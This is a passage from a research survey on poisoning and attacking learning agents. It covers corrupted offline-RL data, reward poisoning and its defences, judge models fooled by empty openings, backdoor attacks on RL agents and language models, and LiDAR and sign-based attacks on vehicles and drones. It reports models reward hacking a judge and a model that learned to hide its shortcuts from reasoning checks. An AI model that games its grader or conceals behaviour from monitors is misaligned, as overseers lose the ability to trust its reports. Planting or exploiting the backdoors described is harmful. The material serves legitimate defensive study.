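| Dynamics | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

For every method that learns from rewards, corrupted rewards did less harm than corrupted observations or dynamics. They could still do harm, though. With corrupted rewards, EDAC scored 38.6 on HalfCheetah but only 4.3 on Walker2d and 2.6 on Hopper. Being pessimistic about actions missing from the data does not protect an agent from false records of the actions in it.

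False next states do so much damage because the training target for each value estimate includes the discounted value of the next state. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 3 per step and γ = 0.99, so that a healthy state's value and its correct target are both 300. Flipping the sign of one reward lowers the target to 294. Replacing the next state with one that looks like a fall, worth 0, lowers the target to 3.

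A few targets with very large errors can dominate training, because the usual method squares each error. RIQL instead uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but weights large ones only in proportion to their size. It also rescales the observations. Finally, it trains several value networks and uses one of their lower estimates, because the estimates tend to vary more on corrupted records. These changes tripled IQL's average score under corrupted dynamics.

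Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness mainly to the way it learns its policy. It imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is how much better the action seems than usual in that state and β is a constant. With β = 3, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as an average one. False rewards can change these weights, but they cannot directly make the policy imitate an action that is absent from the recordings. Yang and colleagues also prove that the loss from corruption grows no faster than the square root of the average corruption per record. More data therefore dilутes a fixed amount of corruption, but does not help if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the records.

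### How far these tests measure an attack

The ranking of rewards, observations and dynamics depends on how much noise each receives, and there is no natural way to equate noise levels across the three. Small random changes to rewards often have little effect, so Yang and colleagues multiplied their random reward noise by 30. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) uses the same factor. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) adopts a harder reward setting for the same reason.

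However, the reward attack that Yang and colleagues call adversarial is fairly mild. It flips the sign of a random 30% of the rewards. For an action with a true reward of r, the average recorded reward is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. These averages all shrink in the same proportion, so with enough data the best policy stays the best. IQL averaged 57.8 under this attack, almost the same as under random noise. An attacker who lowered only the rewards of good actions could do much more damage with the same number of changes.

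More recent tests mostly leave rewards unchanged. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), IQL scored 28.2 on HalfCheetah when 20% of the observations were false. A training method that favors solutions tolerant of small changes to the network's weights raised this to 32.2, a small gain given how much the scores varied between runs. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests its new method with 20%, 30% and 40% of the recorded actions replaced at random. The new method did best at every level on a cube task. In a maze, an older method did better at 20% and 30%, and the new one did best at 40%.

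An agent trained on corrupted rewards may do well in offline tests but still learn slowly once it goes online. Many companies would train an agent in this order, offline first and then online. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that corrupted data can give a policy "heavy tails", which are small probabilities spread over many poor actions. Offline tests don't reveal these tails, because they usually let the agent take only its most likely action. When the agent starts to explore, it samples the poor actions too, and this slows its learning. The effect was strongest for corrupted rewards, and stronger in RIQL than in IQL, although RIQL was designed to resist corruption. The researchers reduced the problem by making the agent less likely to explore actions that are both rare and apparently bad, which improved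 performance by about 13.6% over the method they built on.

### Imitation learners have other weak points

An agent that copies demonstrations uses neither the rewards nor the recorded next states, so it scored the same in Yang and colleagues' tests, 23.8, whichever of the two was corrupted. Across all four kinds of random corruption, its score averaged only 0.4% below its score on uncorrupted data.

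Corrupted demonstrations can harm agents that learn by copying. Yang and colleagues used a trained value network to choose harmful changes to 30% of the recorded actions, and the copying agent's score fell from 35.8 to 14.0 on HalfCheetah and from 16.0 to 5.4 on Walker2d. The attacker needs write access to the demonstrator's actions rather than the rewards, but many companies store both in the same file.

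An imitation learner is immune to false rewards, but it copies bad demonstrations as well as good ones, so it scores low on mixed data even without an attack. IQL with corrupted rewards scored 59.1 on average, more than twice the imitation learner's score. Learning without rewards makes most sense when the demonstrations are consistently good and their source is easier to protect than a reward would be.

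### Planning for every plausible true reward

A designer who suspects that someone has altered the rewards could try to work out what they were before. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows how to do this if the attacker made the smallest possible change that lets a target policy beat every alternative by a margin ε. The size of the change is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards. Such an attacker stops as soon as the margin is reached, so the target policy beats at least one alternative by exactly ε, which is evidence of the attack.

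Suppose an agent has one choice among three actions, with true rewards of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. The attacker wants the agent to choose B with a margin of 0.1. The cheapest way is to lower A by 0.25 and raise B by 0.25:

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that trusts these numbers chooses B and earns 0.4. A defender who knows that the margin is 0.1 can see that B beats A by exactly 0.1 and C by 0.15. If the attacker changed anything, it lowered A and raised B by the same amount. The true rewards must therefore be 0.55 + α for A, 0.65 − α for B and 0.5 for C, for some unknown α ≥ 0.

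The defender now looks for the policy with the best worst case. If the agent chooses A and B with equal probability, α cancels out and the agent earns 0.6 whatever the true rewards were. If it chose B more often than A, a large α could make the result arbitrarily bad. If it chose A more often, its guaranteed reward would fall below 0.6, because A's true reward may be only 0.55. The best policy would have earned 0.8, so the defence recovers half of the loss without finding out how large the attack was.

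In tasks with many steps, Banihashem and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. The calculation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly for small tasks. They prove that the defended policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a chain of four states, the undefended agent scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended agent scored 0.03, and the best possible score was 0.34.

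The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must know the task fully and change the rewards no more than the attack requires. The defender must know how actions lead to new states. The task must have a finite number of states, and every policy must visit all of them. Most importantly, the defender must set an upper limit on the margin. If the real margin is larger, the defender wrongly concludes that nobody has tampered with the rewards and adopts the attacker's policy. If the limit is too high and nobody has attacked, the agent gives up some reward unnecessarily.

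An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore choose a larger margin, which requires changing the rewards more, or make the ties inexact. When random noise was added to the rewards after the attack, the defence could no longer identify all the tied actions and so was less effective, though it still did better than no defence. The attacks by Xu and colleagues would not leave the trace the defence looks for, because they are designed to do damage rather than to reach a target policy with the smallest possible change to the rewards.

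### Human preferences as a reward

Attackers can often reach a language model's source of rewards more easily than the reward signal of a simulated robot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare answers can influence the reward, and so can anyone who can edit the records of their comparisons. If a company also trains on ratings from its users, every user has some influence over the reward.

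Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only send prompts and rate answers. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a harmless answer and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up if the false one appears or a thumbs-down if the harmless one does. After the developer trained the model on such ratings, it was more likely to give the false answer to ordinary prompts too. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

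An attacker who can add preference records directly needs to add relatively few. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs of answers in which the preferred one mentioned a chosen name favourably or unfavourably. Adding pairs equal to 1–5% of the original dataset was enough to make models mention the name with the intended sentiment. As with the offline learners, the records were complete before training, but here the attacker had added new behaviour to the data as well as false judgements about it, so staying close to the data offers little protection.

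### Judge models and program checkers

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Because the judge reads the answer it is grading, the model in training can influence its reward through what it writes, and an outsider can do the same if their text ends up in the answer. Guarding the file that stores the rewards doesn't prevent this kind of observation attack, because the attack works by misleading the judge.

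Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judge models answers with no content and asked whether each one matched a reference solution. GPT-4o accepted a single colon as correct in up to 35% of cases, depending on the set of questions. The phrase "Thought process:", with nothing after it, fooled two large open-weight models in 60–90% of cases. In one training run, the model learned to exploit this weakness without any attacker. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), because an opening phrase was enough to earn the reward.

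The researchers then trained a judge on 20,000 additional examples of empty openings labelled as wrong. It accepted almost none of the phrases they tested, though an adaptive attacker would look for others.

For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the judge with a program that compares the answer with a stored solution or runs tests on the code. Such a program will not accept a colon as a correct answer. Whoever supplies the solutions and tests then has write access to the reward, as does the model if it can edit the test files.

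In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted a checker used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. Rewards for correct answers raised accuracy on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1 and random rewards by 21.4. Much as in the offline results, the training seems to have strengthened useful habits the model already had. Spurious rewards often failed to improve models from other families.

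That result would make false rewards look less dangerous than they are. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the same Qwen model, given the first 60% of each test problem's text, could complete the rest for more than half of the problems, which suggests it had seen them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced consistent improvement. A test the model has already memorised may therefore not reveal that the model's rewards are wrong.

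### Two reward results from 2026

A developer can also corrupt a reward by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts more than to stop taking them, so anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

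Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model favour what its grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Nobody tampered with the rewards or took control of the grader, so the study did not test an outside attack. But if the tendency also holds in deployed models, an attacker who could change what a model believes about its grader might influence its behaviour without altering the rewards.

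## Can poisoned training plant a behaviour that a later observation sets off?

An attacker who corrupts a small part of an agent's training can tie a chosen action to a chosen trigger, such as a grey square in the corner of the screen. The agent behaves normally until it observes the trigger. In many experiments on games and simulated robots, altering at most 1% of the training steps was enough to make agents take the attacker's action more than 90% of the time when they saw the trigger. Language models have the same weakness.

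A backdoor combines a training attack with an observation attack. During training, the attacker adds a trigger to some observations and makes the target action look best in them, usually by altering rewards. The network learns to link the trigger with the action, so showing the agent the trigger later works even if the policy is frozen. At that stage, the attacker doesn't need access to the rewards or a new perturbation for each observation.

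Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, so the agent scores normally. Guessing the trigger is impractical because even if a tester knew it was a square of nine pixels in a particular corner, 256 possible brightness levels per pixel would leave 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, patterns to try.

Input that the task doesn't need also helps the attacker. Many pixels in a camera image don't affect which action is right, so an agent can learn a separate response to them without getting worse at its task. If the agent received only a ball's position and speed instead of an image, the attacker would have less unneeded input to use for a trigger.

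### Planting a backdoor through rewards

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2020), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in A3C agents that played five Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel grey square in the top left corner of the screen and had no role in the games. When the square was present in training, the attacker set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 otherwise.

The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The trained agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the square was present, and played about as well as ordinary agents when it was absent. In Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, the poisoned agents lost a life after an average of 24 to 32 states with the square on the screen, while an ordinary agent lasted 822.

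The success of the Breakout attack depended on how many states the attacker altered and when. The attack failed when the attacker altered a million states, because the agent no longer learned to play. It also failed when all 20,000 altered states came at the beginning, middle or end of training instead of at regular intervals.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved in *SleeperNets* (2024) that fixed rewards of this kind don't work in every task. They give a simple example in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An agent can either end the run at once, for a reward of 0, or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the second choice is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to end the run when it sees the trigger, and gives it +1 for doing so and −1 for moving on. Ending the run is then worth 1, but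 moving on is still worth −1 + 9 = 8.

A larger fixed reward would work here, but in some tasks no fixed reward gives the attacker both a reliable trigger and normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. For instance, an agent might learn to take a slow route to its goal to collect more of the attacker's bonuses, and a tester could notice the delay.

The SleeperNets attack waits until a run has finished, then adjusts each false reward to offset what happened later. It estimates the value of the state that followed each triggered one and subtracts the discounted value from the reward. In the example, the agent gets −9 for moving on, which cancels the later 9 and makes moving on worth 0, while ending the run is worth 1. The attack also corrects the reward on the step before the trigger, so that the false rewards don't change the value of ordinary states.

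Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these altered rewards always takes the target action when it observes the trigger, and otherwise acts optimally for the original task. A trained network only approximates the best policy, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time in six tasks, including driving and trading simulations, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal reward on average. In the trading task, the attacker poisoned as little as 0.0006% of the training steps.

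### When limits on rewards help

SleeperNets may need very large false rewards. With γ = 0.99, the attacker in the example would have to report a reward of −99 in a task where true rewards are 0 or 1. A developer can reject such a reward or clip it to the normal range. The attacker could then make ending the run worth at most 1, while moving on would still be worth 99.

In their second paper, Rathbun and colleagues tested the older attacks under this limit, along with Q-Incept, a new attack that works within it. The table shows, for five of the seven tasks, how often agents took the target action when they saw the trigger.

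| Task | Training steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Simulated network defence | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Merging onto a highway | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

The limit stopped the older attacks almost completely in three of these tasks, but not in Breakout. The target action there was to do nothing, which often does the player no harm for several steps, so a small false reward is enough to make it look best.

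Q-Incept gets around the limit on rewards by also falsifying the record of the agent's actions. It finds steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action, so the agent learns from a record in which the target action led to a good result. In the example with γ = 0.9, ending the run would appear to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, although every reward lies between 0 and 1. A developer who limits rewards therefore has to protect the stored actions too.

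Highway merging was the hardest task to attack. Rathbun and colleagues think this is partly because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger, and partly because a crash ends the run, so the agent loses all later reward. Designers may be able to use such features to make agents less vulnerable, but an agent is still far from safe when the attack succeeds 62% of the time.

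### Backdoors without false rewards

An attacker may be able to plant a triggered behaviour without changing the rewards. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) altered only the images an agent trained on. They calculated small changes that made each ordinary training update also push the policy towards the attacker's action. In Breakout, they altered 5% of the images by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. A watermark over a quarter of the screen then made the agents choose the target action with a probability of 97% to 99.5%. The agents' normal scores fell only slightly.

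Seaquest, a more complicated game, was harder to attack. In one version, the trigger was a particular game situation, and the researchers altered 25% of the training data. The agents chose the target action in that situation with a probability of 66% to 93%, depending on the action. For three of the four target actions, their average score fell by 44% to 50%, which an ordinary test would probably reveal. The attacker also needs white-box access to the agent during training. When the researchers calculated the changes using a different agent, the attack failed even though they altered every training image.

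A malicious simulator can plant a triggered behaviour without access to the agent's rewards or network. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that occasionally adds a trigger to the observations it sends to the agent. If the agent then takes any action other than the attacker's target action, the simulator carries out random actions for the next few steps. Random actions usually turn out badly, so the agent's true rewards fall and it learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger.

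With the trigger in 1% of training steps, simulated robots learned to respond to it with the target action 92% to 98.5% of the time. Atari agents did so at least 97.6% of the time with the trigger in only 0.3% of training steps. In all seven tasks, average performance without the trigger was at most about 6% below normal. The backdoor also worked on physical robots. A developer could therefore train a compromised agent even with a perfect reward function computed on a secure machine.

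Datasets and ready-made policies can carry backdoors too. The attack in *CS-GBA* (2026) targets offline learners by adding a trigger to selected records and giving those records a high reward, such as the 75th percentile of the dataset's rewards. A check for impossible values would not catch this. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who pays someone else to train a policy or downloads a finished one. The supplier then controls the entire training process, and the user may have no training data to inspect.

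An attacker must also be able to produce the trigger once the agent is in use. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that earlier work largely ignored this problem in systems with several sensors, where an attacker may be able to influence the camera but not the other readings.

### How many documents poison a language model?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text to poison it. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to poison. If the attacker needed 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens, they would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

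Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to train a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents but on none with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

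The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The trigger probably explains much of this. In the reward attacks without a trigger, genuine rewards can correct the agent's estimates, but training on clean text that never contains the trigger phrase is unlikely to remove a model's response to it.

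The experiment covered simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, switching from English to German or complying with a harmful request. Training an agent to carry out a complicated plan when it sees the trigger may take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model safe and helpful, and earlier studies of this were inconclusive.

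### Correct rewards can still teach a backdoor

Programs that check answers to mathematics or coding problems are harder to fool than judge models, but the training problems can still be poisoned. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 altered prompts to the training set, about 2% of the total, without changing the checker. With these prompts, the checker's rewards reinforced unsafe answers as well as correct solutions.

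The researchers tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each on mathematics, science and coding. When harmful requests included the trigger, models trained on clean data gave harmful answers to 15% of them, and models trained on the poisoned data gave harmful answers to 69%, averaged over these 15 combinations. Without the trigger, the two groups' safety scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Their task scores differed by at most 1.4 points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

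Two hundred prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, much like the 250 documents. The two results are not directly comparable, because these training sets contained only thousands of problems and the models had already learned language. But both suggest that a developer should ask how many examples an outsider could add, rather than what percentage of the training set they would make up.

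### How well do defences work?

Of these defences, only controlling where training data come from acts before the backdoor exists. Even an imperfect filter can help. If it removed 90% of poisoned documents, only 25 of 250 would remain, which is probably too few to plant a backdoor. But the attacker could compensate by planting 2,500, still only about 0.0016% of the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiment. For simulators, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house code that a developer can inspect, although they admit that inspection can miss things.

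Poisoned records are hard to find after training because there are so few of them. Kiourti and colleagues tried a method that sorts a network's internal responses into groups, but the poisoned records, at 0.025% of the data, were too few to form their own group. They had more success with Neural Cleanse, a program that looks for a small input change that always produces the same output. In Breakout, it found a pattern close to the grey square. But it failed on a version of the attack in which the trigger makes the agent act almost at random, because there is no single output to look for.

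A developer can also clean the agent's observations while it is in use. One defence uses a set of clean observations to learn which patterns are normal, then removes everything else. On Q*bert, it reduced Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. Rathbun and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, which trained the agent to respond to whatever remained of the trigger after cleaning. No setting of the defence could stop this attack without ruining the agent's play. The defence is also unsuitable for an agent trained in a malicious simulator, because the developer has no clean observations.

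Three defences from 2026 look at the agent's behaviour instead:

- Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, found that backdoors shift a policy's action probabilities even when no trigger is present. Their system uses these shifts to detect and suppress suspicious actions, and did better than earlier defences against several attacks.
- *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a statistical model's uncertainty to judge each step separately. Its single-player tests used TrojDRL, an attack that is several years older than the defence.
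- *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with triggers that consist of another agent's actions. It searches for sequences of actions that make the agent earn very little reward, then steers the policy away from them.

An adaptive attacker might train the agent to keep its action probabilities close to normal, or might choose a target action that reduces the agent's reward only slightly. *Plan2Cleanse*'s search would probably miss the second kind of backdoor.

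For language models, further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 additional training steps, and how fast it faded depended on how the attacker had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

How the attacker planted the backdoor also affects how well defences work. Guo and colleagues tested two backdoor defences, CleanGen and CROW, on a 3-billion-parameter model. The defences reduced the backdoor's success rate from 79% to between 23% and 29% when the researchers had planted it with 200 example answers, but only from 69% to between 57% and 61% when they had planted it through the checker's rewards. Two general defences against harmful requests left the latter rate at 56.5% and 61.5%. However, this attack needs a long set of instructions as its trigger, so a filter that looks for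 such instructions might catch it more easily than a backdoor triggered by a single phrase.

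## Do several sensors protect a vehicle, drone or robot?

Several sensors protect a physical agent if an attacker cannot fool enough of them at once and if the agent does something safe when they disagree. Many systems fail one of these conditions. One object can mislead different kinds of sensor at the same time, and a network that merges their data may rely too heavily on the sensor under attack.

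### False observations without a break-in

Most of the attacks described so far altered numbers inside the agent's software. An attacker can instead target a car, drone or robot arm by changing the scene or the signals that reach its sensors. A printed or projected pattern can make a camera-based detector miss an object or misidentify it. The pattern may be plainly visible, but it has to work from many distances and angles and in different light.

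A LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses. If an echo returns after time t, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light, so an object whose echo takes 267 nanoseconds is 40 metres away. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds earlier makes the object seem 15 metres closer. False pulses can also mask the real echoes, so that the LiDAR misses a pedestrian. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that plain mirrors can create phantom obstacles or hide real ones, and that they triggered hazardous driving in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

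False satellite-navigation signals can gradually replace the real ones and shift a vehicle's estimated position. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, notes that attackers can usually control this shift only to within metres. Sound can disturb motion sensors, though the attacker has to be close and well aligned. If a language model controls the machine, a written sign may be enough to mislead it.

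### Where a modular stack can catch a false reading

Many self-driving cars use a modular stack, in which separate programs handle separate stages. A phantom car in the LiDAR data has to survive each one:

1. Perception finds objects. The camera may show an empty road where the LiDAR shows a car.
2. Tracking links objects from one frame to the next. It tolerates brief errors, so the attacker usually has to keep the phantom in place over many frames.
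3. Prediction forecasts movement. Apollo, another open-source driving system, makes no forecast for objects that are barely moving, which blocks some attacks that make a parked car seem about to pull out.
4. Planning chooses a path. A phantom far from that path has no effect.
5. Control turns the path into steering and braking. Checks here catch large or lasting deviations better than subtle ones.

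An attack that fools a detector in a laboratory may therefore have no effect on a car's driving. But later stages can magnify an error. A phantom object is easier to create at medium range than close to the car, and the prediction stage can extend its path so that a collision seems imminent.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this magnification on recorded driving data. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for a forecast, so the system stopped predicting the car's path. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The researchers inserted these errors directly into the software, so the tests don't show how easily an attacker could cause them from the roadside.

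Some detectors combine several LiDAR scans, so false points can enter their memory. *ATLAS* (2026) provides altered versions of a Waymo driving dataset for measuring how such errors build up.

### When fusion helps

Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors. How well it protects the system depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. The table shows how many sensors an attacker must fool under three simple rules.

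| Rule | To hide a real obstacle | To create a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 2 | 1 |
| Brake only if both sensors report it | 1 | 2 |
| Brake if at least two of three report it | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, a rule that makes one attack harder leaves the other easy. If a car also slowed down whenever its sensors disagreed, an attacker who fooled one sensor could delay the car but would find it harder to cause a crash.

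These counts help only if fooling one sensor doesn't also fool the next. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera in 20% of frames and from the LiDAR in 20%. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian in 4% of frames. If the same object causes both failures, both sensors could miss the pedestrian in as many as 20% of frames.

Some of the best evidence for sensor fusion comes from position estimation. In road-vehicle tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser returns to shift the position estimated by three popular LiDAR-based methods by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a stronger attack and a defence that checks the LiDAR's estimate against motion sensors. The defence suppressed sudden errors, but its settings are hard to choose for an unknown route. A gradual shift is harder to catch because it can look like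 ordinary sensor drift.

Other attacks fool several sensors at once, which breaks the assumption that sensors fail independently. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape hides it from systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes another object that misleads camera, LiDAR and radar together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added matching false objects to the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded scenes and fooled a fusion model 85.5% of the time. They simulated the sensor data, so the false objects lined up perfectly across both sensors, which may be hard to achieve on a road.

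An attacker may not need to fool both sensors. Modern systems often fuse sensor data inside a neural network, which learns how much weight to give each input and has no explicit rule for handling disagreement. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports successful attacks on camera-LiDAR models through the camera alone, even though the LiDAR supplies most of the information about distance. Delays can also cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

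Despite the many published attacks, there is limited evidence on whether combining sensors protects a vehicle. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The other 55 show that individual sensors are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence about a car that combines them.

### LiDARs with built-in protection

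Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses. Some also send pulses in pairs separated by a secret interval, called a fingerprint, and reject echoes that don't match it. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. Random timing makes it much harder to place a phantom object precisely, but it doesn't stop an attacker from flooding the sensor with pulses, some of which may match the fingerprint by chance.

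Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested such attacks on a private road. When a person drove the car at 60 km/h, a flooding attack hid a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance.

A second attack targeted a LiDAR with fingerprinting. At 50 to 60 metres, the detection software always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. But at 20 to 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian in about half of all cases with or without the attack, so the attack seems to have had little effect at the distance where it would matter most.

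The researchers also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at up to 5 km/h. In another test, while driving at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a phantom wall and stayed there until the attack ended. These tests show that false readings can cause a real collision, but the vehicle detected obstacles with a single LiDAR, so they don't show that the attacks would work on a car with several kinds of sensor.

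*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that randomises both the interval between the two pulses and their relative strength, so an attacker has to match both. With a pedestrian standing 40 metres away, 73% of measurements survived a flooding attack, compared with none without the protection. The researchers tested the chip indoors and applied the strength check afterwards to recorded data, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. They also note that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence.

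### End-to-end drivers and misleading signs

An end-to-end driving system uses one learned model to turn camera images into driving decisions. Extra sensors can feed into the same model, but the system may have no separate list of objects or tracks to check. Checks can then catch a false reading only before it enters the model or after the model chooses an action.

Some driving systems based on language models produce intermediate text. DriveLM, for example, answers questions such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead before it decides what to do. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied whether signs could mislead DriveLM and two drone systems. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the other had to find a particular police car. The attack, called command hijacking, is a physical form of prompt injection.

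The researchers optimised the wording and appearance of each sign on one set of images, then tested the sign on another set. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

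InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the signs did not cause all of its mistakes under attack. Both models are much less capable than the best current ones, which may respond differently.

The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. For drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with good wording in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for signs with poor wording in optimised colours. Optimising both raised the rate to 73% on the images used to design the signs. Signs in Spanish, Chinese and mixed Spanish and English also worked in the driving examples.

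In a flight simulator, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone flew there in 92% of runs. For a physical test, they printed signs telling a small robot car to proceed even though another vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o gave the wrong command for 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with it to one side. InternVL's rates, in the same order, were 17%, 54% and 42%. The researchers scored the models' answers to photographs taken by the car, and did not test driving on a road or a real drone in flight.

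The camera reads the sign correctly, but the model then treats the text as an instruction or as reliable evidence, and a second sensor would not correct that error. A LiDAR could still detect the obstacle, but this would help only if its reading could overrule the model. In one answer, GPT-4o warned that the robot car might hit something, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A separate rule that blocked forward motion after such a warning would have caught that error.

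### Robots that turn images into movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs a robot's movements. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested robot arms for which each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Like many end-to-end driving systems, these models have no separate stage where another program could check how they have interpreted the images.

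Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, attacked five robot policies in simulation with a patterned square placed under an object. They designed the pattern using only the internals of one policy, FastWAM, then tried it on the other four. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks, out of 400 attempts per entry.

| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
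|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 33% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 26% |

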